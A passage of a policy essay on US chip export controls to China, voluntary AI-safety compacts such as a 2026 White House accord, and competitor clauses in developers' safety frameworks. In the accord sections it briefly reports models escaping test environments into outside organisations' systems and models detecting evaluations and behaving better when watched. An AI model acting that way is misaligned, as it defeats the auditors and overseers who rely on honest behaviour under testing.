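Chinese companies also have less money to spend on chips. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Meanwhile, distillation, published research, and smuggled and rented chips help them catch up. According to Grunewald, financing documents suggest that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. A three-month gap could mean that the controls don't work, or that enforcement has been too weak to test them.

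DeepSeek has become the standard example for both sides of the debate over the controls. Its technical report for V3 gives the final training run as 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. The H800, like the A800, complied with the 2022 rule without losing any calculating speed. Chinese companies legally bought about 116,000 of them before the rule changed in October 2023, and V3's final run used under 2% of that number. The run is therefore mostly evidence of a weakness in the 2022 rule, though opponents of the controls took it as proof that clever engineers can get around a shortage.

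The published hours also leave out the experiments before the final run, which may have needed many more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had little reason to make American policy look effective, so his complaint is decent evidence that the controls hurt. Since then, researchers have reported signs of banned Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such signs wouldn't by themselves show a violation, since a developer could have rented the chips abroad.

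A sudden rule change tests the controls better than a comparison between countries does. After the United States restricted compute rentals in November 2026, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, reportedly had trouble with GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to over a year if it loses its overseas compute. Zhipu's delay could have other causes, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast. But if Chinese releases slow down in 2027 while other open-weight developers keep their pace, that would be the strongest evidence so far that compute restrictions hold models back.

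### Selling the H20 and the H200

American chip companies lose sales when the controls work, and the government has repeatedly been willing to give some of those sales back.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia couldn't sell its remaining H20s elsewhere and recorded a $4.5 billion charge. Buyers looked for substitutes, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. The most sought-after was the B200, which is much more powerful than the H20.

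The administration reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Critics questioned whether this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging for licence applications. They also thought it made a security rule look like something companies could pay to avoid. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not issued any regulation requiring the 15% payment.

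Little money changed hands, because China then restricted imports of the H20 itself.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue. To avoid taxing an export, the government collects its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China. The government would collect about $4.5 billion if Chinese customers spent as much on H200s as they had on H20s, so it has a financial interest in approving sales.

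Nvidia donated $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project a couple of months before the decision, as Huang confirmed to senators. Trump also owns Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. The timing makes the official reasons harder to accept without question, though it doesn't show that the donation affected the decision.

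Nvidia argues that banning sales gives the Chinese market to Huawei and leads Chinese programmers to learn to work without American technology. It has also argued in licence applications that China's military is unlikely to depend on American chips. Kondi's evidence of purchases by institutes with defence ties weakens the second claim, at least for research.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) made the opposing case about the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip for China with over 12 times the H20's power. It argued that selling the chip would let Chinese developers build supercomputers as good as American ones at a similar cost. It also argued that when factories can't meet worldwide demand, every chip sold to China is one that an American customer doesn't get. The January 2026 rule partly addressed this second objection for the H200 by capping sales to China at half the volume sold for use in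 the United States.

Beijing again did more than Washington to keep the chips out. The United States approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, but Forkast reports that the deals stalled pending Chinese permission. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. The small number of legal sales in 2026 is therefore little evidence of American resolve.

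The US government kept its ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules for Southeast Asia despite the cost to Nvidia. By then the Megaspeed scandal had made inaction politically damaging. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The controls have survived pressure from exporters, but their strictness has changed with trade negotiations, lobbying and scandal. A company or government planning to rely on a lead in compute can't assume that the same rules will be in force a year later.

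### Pressure on safety

Supporters say the controls allow more time to test models and prepare defences. The compute figures are evidence for this. If Moonshot does need a year between major models, its American competitors will have less to fear from it.

Critics answer that the controls make China try harder to build its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Those companies might have bought from Nvidia if they could rely on its supply. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) links Huawei's rise to both Beijing's preference for domestic hardware and the stalled H200 shipments.

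China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022, so the controls can't fully explain its effort to make its own chips. Beijing's unenthusiastic response to the H200 suggests that easing the controls now wouldn't end that effort. A critic can reply that the original restrictions convinced China not to depend on American suppliers and that a later offer can't reverse this, and the sales figures are consistent with both accounts.

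Huawei's revenue has risen 60%, yet it still produces under 4% as much compute as Nvidia, so the push the controls gave Chinese chipmaking hasn't so far made up for the lost hardware. China's effort also matters for safety, because a determined country with too few chips may cut back on testing to keep up. In the race models, a rival is most likely to gamble when it is capable, hostile and just behind the leader. China looks like that rival judging by Kimi's three-month lag, but its tenth of the world's compute suggests a more distant one. Nobody has measured whether Chinese developers test less because of the controls.

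It is hard to find an American developer that has tested a model for longer and cited the chip controls as the reason. In the closest cases, developers held back models or methods to protect other people's systems. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 gave software companies time to repair flaws. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used encryption. The companies told the government first and are withholding their methods while users move to newer standards.

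Both companies were able to do this because they were ahead of other developers. If an equally capable developer elsewhere had found the same weaknesses first, it might have exploited them. However, it isn't clear how much of that lead came from chip controls. Neither company slowed development of its next model.

American politicians mostly talk about the lead as something to defend. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, opened the December hearing by saying that neither losing the AI race nor sitting it out was an option (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, an exception, wanted both to keep chips from China's military and to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home.

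Even a much larger lead over China would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google racing one another, since all three can buy Nvidia's best chips.

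## How compacts among AI companies are built

Any restraint on the race among American developers has to come from domestic law or from promises the companies make. The companies have made several sets of promises since 2023. Five questions describe each set: who signs, what they promise, who checks that they comply, what they publish, and what happens if they break a promise.

A weakness in one part of a compact can make the others ineffective. If a firm makes a promise about testing time but nobody checks it, or an auditor reports only to the firm's own board, rivals can't tell whether the firm is keeping its promise.

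| | White House, July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who signs** | 7 American firms, later 16 | 4 American firms, later joined by Amazon and Meta | 16 firms from several continents, later 20 | 6 American firms |
| **What they promise** | Eight pledges, including outside testing and protection of weights | Joint research and shared warnings | A safety framework with limits on risk | Four layers of controls and audits |
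| **Who checks** | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Mostly the firm itself | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| **What they publish** | A report on each major new model | Technical reports, but not the warnings | The framework | Nothing required |
| **What a breach costs** | No penalty | At most, membership | No penalty | No penalty |

### Three earlier compacts

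On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House. They promised to have outside experts help test new models before release, to share information about dangers with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to report publicly on what each major new model could do and where it fell short. Most of these promises applied only to models more powerful than the best ones already released.

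Some of these pledges are worded so loosely that they are hard to break. For example, a company that lets one outside expert test a model for an afternoon has arguably kept its promise on testing.

On July 26, 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice. The Forum has its own staff, so it can keep working out details after the announcement, but it doesn't inspect its members. In March 2025 it said its members had agreed to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to their models, and model abilities that could cause serious harm.

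Companies made the Seoul commitments at an international summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, the levels of risk the company would consider intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

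That is the strongest promise in any of the four compacts, because it can stop a release. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, so a company that wants to keep releasing models can set its thresholds very high.

The Seoul commitments also had a wider international membership than the other compacts. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed at the start, and two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Eight months after the summit, the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List. Compacts and export controls can therefore conflict, because one government may cut off chips to a company that another treats as a partner in safety.

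### Who signed the 2026 accord

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, got the idea for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence while talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win support for it. The companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, about a week after the dinner.

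Zuckerberg and Huang signed for their companies, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. President Trump also signed. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later documents list SpaceX as the signatory.

More than 30 people attended the lunch, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), but only those six executives signed. The most important companies that did not sign were Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the lunch, and both companies had joined all three earlier compacts. Microsoft develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon makes the open-weight model Ergo. The accord does not require either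 company to hire an auditor, even though a customer who finds the audited companies too slow or too strict could easily switch to one of them.

No foreign developer signed the accord. Nvidia signed it, although it mainly sells chips to the other signatories. It also trains some models, but it probably affects safety most through its choice of customers, which the accord doesn't cover.

### The four layers

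The text is under 400 words and centers on a system of four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. While a company is testing a new model, the model could escape its test environment and get into a stranger's server.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also has to make sure they don't hack other systems. These controls should prevent the break-in or at least set off an alarm.
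2. **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company makes sure that the alarm worked and that somebody fixed the hole.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls and the monitoring work.
4. **An independent board committee.** A group of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company deals with the problem.

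The example is realistic, because Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents during testing (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The fourth layer addresses the problem that executives can ignore their own safety experts. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee lets such warnings reach directors without going through the executives. It is less useful at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

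The third layer is weaker than it looks because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company that runs 400 tests for dangerous biological knowledge and one that runs four can both pass, as long as each ran the tests it meant to run. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg describing the purpose in similar terms, as giving people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend".

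The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could fix the problem with the audits by settling how many tests a careful company runs. But the accord sets no timetable for the meetings and doesn't require anyone to adopt the resulting standards or practices.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord includes no level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. A company has to fix the problems it finds, but it could release the model first.

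Under Trump's voluntary AI safety pact, each company hires its own evaluator, although Musk joked that the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework". Rival developers might be better evaluators, since they know the subject and have good reason to be strict. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the companies can apparently choose their evaluators and keep the findings private, and that the text specifies no repercussions for breaking the agreement.

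### The deadlines of 3 December 2026

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The White House published a set of deadlines that evening, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). They leave a good deal open:

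| Step | Deadline | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can delay a release |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the audit covers and when it must finish |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | How many years the timeline can run |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | Whether the six companies' standards must match |
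| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | What follows if the meeting is late or finds a breach |

The statement uses looser wording for the board meeting than for the other steps. The companies "will aim to" hold the meeting by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

There is also a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December 2026 and receive the first report in 2028 without missing a deadline. This gap matters a great deal because, in the repeated game, slow detection can make cheating worthwhile. The board committees will probably have no finished audit to read at their first meeting, which is due only a month after the auditors start. They may not have had the minimum standards for long either, because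 those are due by the same date as the meeting.

The word "internal" in "minimum internal standards" is another weak point, because six companies could each write a different minimum. The company with the lowest minimum would then have a cost advantage over the rest, which is what a compact is meant to prevent.

The accord also leaves the choice of auditor open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then audit its own work, or agree to a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Customers might then mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in rules that favour accredited auditors. But her objection is still fair, and financial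 auditors have to follow rules on independence for much the same reasons.

Recent models can often tell when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. This problem, which accountants don't face, means that even a well-qualified, independent auditor with access to all of a company's records may see a model behave better than it usually does.

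### Enforcement without penalties

Rost uses a three-part test of accountability from political science: somebody must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration meets all three conditions for medical devices, because it reviews them before sale, questions manufacturers and can order recalls. Under the accord, the only body that comes close to meeting them is the board committee, which belongs to the company it is supposed to hold to account.

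Outsiders still have several ways to penalize a company that breaches the accord, but all of them depend on conditions that the accord only partly provides.

Companies in a compact can warn one another about safety flaws. If Anthropic finds a way past its own safeguards that probably works on Google's models too, a warning lets Google fix the flaw before criminals find it. This makes everyone safer without any need to punish cheating. It also shows each company that the others are doing real safety work, which builds trust when each will cooperate only if it expects the others to, a situation known as a stag hunt. Companies need a secure channel, an agreed list of what to report, and some assurance that rivals won't use disclosed flaws in their advertising. The Frontier Model Forum provides much of this for its members. However, companies have good reasons to keep their most useful information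 private. For example, revealing how long they tested their latest model could help competitors guess their release dates. Competition law can also limit what rivals are allowed to tell one another.

**Reputation.** Suppose a company can earn an extra $200 million by cutting four weeks of testing, but would lose customers worth $1 billion if they found out. Cheating pays if the chance of discovery is below 20%. A public audit could raise the chance well above that, while an audit that only the board sees may hardly change it. Reputational pressure therefore depends on publishing audits, which the 2026 accord leaves out. The promise also has to be specific enough for outsiders to recognise a breach. Researchers can more easily score a company on whether it published a safety framework than on whether its controls are "robust".

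**Common standards and customers.** Business software already has a voluntary standard, SOC 2, that customers enforce. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. American law doesn't generally require the report, but many large buyers won't sign a contract without it, so software companies pay for one. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2 with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. An AI company would find such a standard hard to ignore if banks and hospitals insisted on it.

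For this to work, buyers need a common standard to write into their contracts and an acceptable supplier to switch to. They also have to care about the danger. A bank will ask whether a model leaks its customers' account details, but it has much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The audits would also have to be affordable, as Desai points out, or smaller developers would stay outside the system.

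**Staff.** Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, and they know things that auditors may take months to find out. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He was back within five days. The episode showed that staff have great power, but they used it to defeat an independent board, which the accord relies on as its last layer. Many also owned shares whose value depended on the company's success.

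Employees who want to enforce a safety promise need to know what their company promised and be free to speak about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. The accord lets the internal team take concerns to the board, but it does not protect a member who goes to the press or a regulator instead.

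An insurer that would have to pay for an AI accident has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more if its safety controls are poor. How much this changes the developer's behaviour depends on the amounts. If a company pays $50 million a year in premiums, a 20% discount for passing an audit saves it $10 million, which is trivial next to the $200 million it could earn by cutting its testing. Refusing to insure the company would matter more, because many large customers won't buy from an uninsured supplier.

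Insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and they have little for frontier models. They also need courts to hold developers liable, since a company that can't lose a lawsuit has little reason to buy liability insurance. An insurer with a policy limit of $1 billion has no more reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one, because it would pay the same for either. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate accidents than to the catastrophes that worry many safety researchers.

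### Faster than law, or a substitute for it?

Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that law is too slow for this technology. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, while the White House accord took about a week. Companies can also revise a pledge as soon as they learn something new, but a legislature may need years to correct a bad definition.

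Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, thinks the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Zuckerberg called it "a start". David Sacks compared the meeting to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference where 44 countries planned the post-war economic order.

The companies agreed to the accord quickly, partly because it required little of them. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what it required or had previously promised to. Turning the text into tasks with dates took another two months, and the harder questions about standards and audits are still open. A fairer comparison with the AI Act would count the time until the first independent audit report, whose date is still unknown.

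Critics fear that a pledge lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. The timing supports this worry. Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries, not including the United States, had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. Basu says the accord formalises self-regulation as Washington's response to a run of safety failures.

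It is hard to prove that a pledge prevented a law, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the pledge. The 2023 commitments, at least, did not prevent a binding rule. Three months after the first seven companies accepted them, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months later.

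The accord allows for its steps to become law "over time". The French lawyer Eric Barbry told New Vision that companies can't simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation are growing, though he also asked who would punish them for a breach. If he is right, the companies will comply partly because they fear stricter regulation. A politician who cites the accord as a reason not to legislate would then weaken one of the few pressures on the companies to keep it.

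## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

The accord's signatories accepted their duties regardless of how the others behave. Several developers' own safety frameworks, however, contain competitor clauses, which strengthen or weaken a firm's safety promises according to what its rivals do. Such a clause can keep a careful firm from falling behind careless ones, but it can also leave every firm waiting for another to be careful first.

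The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first framework of its kind when Anthropic published it in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

### How the exception became the rule

The original policy matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards. If a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the early wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". Anthropic continued to give this impression for more than two years. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both call the policy "a public commitment not to train or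 deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

The promise had an exception from the beginning. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example, which Williams and Freund quote, was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defence. The October 2024 exception was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. That developer no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a disaster. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

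On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and another that the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise was a collective-action problem. The danger to the public depends on all developers, so if one stops to build safeguards while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. But Anthropic acknowledged in the same passage that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was giving up the promise before any rival had forced it to.

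Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models, such as security that could withstand the best-equipped state attackers.

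The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are:

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | October 2024 to February 2026 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| They have strong safeguards | Full safeguards | Matches theirs |
| At least one important rival is careless | May loosen its safeguards | Follows its own plan |
| It can't tell | Full safeguards | Follows its own plan |

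The table leaves out the case where Anthropic is well ahead of everyone. The last row may well apply most often, because Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

### What stayed in force

Anthropic kept every protection it already had. It still promises to maintain filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, controls on who can get exemptions from those filters, and its existing security measures.

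Anthropic weakened its promises about future models. It no longer promises security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, which is now only on the industry list. It also no longer promises that, once a model can replace a junior researcher, it will make a written case that it has dealt with the dangers.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some it hasn't released. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must approve the report.

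The roadmap goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met several of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself, so this is better evidence that it is working on safety than that its systems are safe.

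### The three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three duties that depend on competitors. The two strongest apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence needed | Duty |
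|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | "Clear evidence" about all competitors | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Delay development and release until it can, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors with strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
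| A rival's better safeguard | A rival's measure is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about that measure | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

Neither duty to delay covers a close race against a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic and its only competitor are both a few months away from a highly capable model, and the competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic owes no delay because it has no clear lead and its competitor lacks strong safety measures. In the race models, firms have the most to gain from cutting corners in a close contest like this. If there are several competitors, a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from its duty to match the others.

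Export controls could affect whether Anthropic has to delay. Under the clauses, a competitor counts only if it has a highly capable model or will have one soon. If chip controls kept a careless foreign developer far enough behind, that developer would no longer count, and Anthropic could be required to delay when it otherwise would not be. This link between export controls and a company's safety promises is unusually direct, though probably unintended.

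Anthropic can still be more careful than the clauses require. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

A bigger difficulty is knowing when a model is "highly capable". Models reach the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in that time.

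On 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on what it expected from future models, having said a day earlier that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it meant or when they would arrive, so outsiders can't tell whether the company is "about to" have such a model in the sense of Appendix A.

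Even people with access to the data disagree. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined confidential material from Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that models from July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, just under the required 2, and most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

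If these researchers can't be sure about Anthropic's own models, Anthropic will rarely have "clear evidence" about a competitor's unreleased ones. Competitors will have the same trouble with Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because releasing it might help other developers go faster. This secrecy makes commercial sense and may slow the race, but it hides what a rival would need to see before matching Anthropic's caution.

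### The clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had competitor clauses before Anthropic rewrote its own. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

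In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some safeguards in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry. Whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did too. It set no detailed test for deciding when it would adopt them.

Like Anthropic's 2024 exception, OpenAI's clause makes strong safeguards the default and requires evidence of a careless rival to loosen them. Google DeepMind's is closer to Anthropic's current approach. Of the three companies, only OpenAI requires itself to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival, but that requirement is weak if the rival has almost none.

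The condition about overall risk also has a weakness. Suppose one careless release creates a 10% chance of disaster, and each further developer that loosens its safeguards adds one percentage point. Five more developers could each call their own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to 15%.

### Three firms that promise to match each other

Imagine three firms, A, B and C, that review their safeguards every quarter. Each promises to be strict if both others were strict in the previous quarter. Otherwise it will be lax, which is cheaper.

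If all three firms start out strict, each sees two strict rivals and stays strict. If all three start out lax, no firm's promise requires it to change, so they stay lax. Both outcomes are stable, and every firm keeps its promise in both.

A mixed start ends badly:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Strict | Strict | Lax |
| Second quarter | Lax | Lax | Strict |
| Third quarter | Lax | Lax | Lax |

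C sees two strict rivals and becomes strict, as promised, but by then A and B have become lax in response to C's earlier laxity. Of the eight possible starting positions (two choices for each of three firms), only the one in which all three are strict leads to lasting strictness. The other seven end with everyone lax.

A firm can't easily fix this alone. In the earlier two-firm payoffs, a firm that complies while its rival cheats earns 0, but would earn 1 if it cheated too. A strict firm facing two lax ones would similarly lose money, and these promises wouldn't oblige either of them to follow its example.

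A firm that mistakes a strict rival for a lax one can also bring down the whole arrangement, because it becomes lax itself and the others then respond. Each of the three firms judges two rivals every quarter, which makes 24 judgements a year. If firms make this mistake 5% of the time, the chance of a year without one is 0.95^24, or 29%. Demanding "strong evidence" that rivals are careful probably makes the mistake more common. Published audits would make it rarer.

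A more generous promise works much better. Suppose each firm agrees to be strict if at least one of the others was. Seven of the eight starting positions now lead to everyone being strict, because a single strict firm can bring the other two along. If all three start lax, they still stay lax. The generous promise can also leave a firm strict while a rival is lax, which a competitor clause is supposed to prevent. Anthropic's promise to copy a rival's better safeguard is of this kind, but it limits the risk by covering only measures that burden Anthropic no more than they burden the rival. Such a promise could get a good filter adopted across the industry, but probably not a six-month delay.

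So matching clauses can preserve cooperation, but something else has to start it. A compact or a law could do this by having every firm tighten its safeguards on the same day.

A company may also benefit from being the first to adopt a safety practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. If the reward for going first were big enough, a lax industry would not stay lax. Easier recruitment may be reason enough to publish a risk report, but it is less likely to make up for months of lost sales. Amodei also has an obvious interest in believing that his company's example works.

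### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large stake in the company's success, but he also admits things that are unflattering to the company.

One is that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to stop work, at great cost. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were less capable or safeguards more adequate, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. A strict rule can therefore make a company less honest with itself, especially when the company also judges whether the rule applies.

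He also argues that a lone pause would achieve little. Developers may be unable for a long time to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic tightened its protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly enough that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on the basis of such inconclusive evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

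Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic was the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. Any rival in a prisoner's dilemma would do that, so he seems to be making the stronger claim that some rivals would refuse even a joint pause. If he is right, Anthropic's promise could not have led them to cooperate. The claim is hard to check because he doesn't name these companies.

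Karnofsky argues that if Anthropic had kept the old policy and planned to use its exception when the time came, staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans. He also argues that abandoning safeguards at the last moment would have sent other companies a worse message than revising the policy early and openly. He doesn't expect any frontier company to slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like this.

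### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a believable warning to governments because it would have been costly for Anthropic. They doubt that a report admitting to high risk would cause the same alarm if Anthropic released the model anyway.

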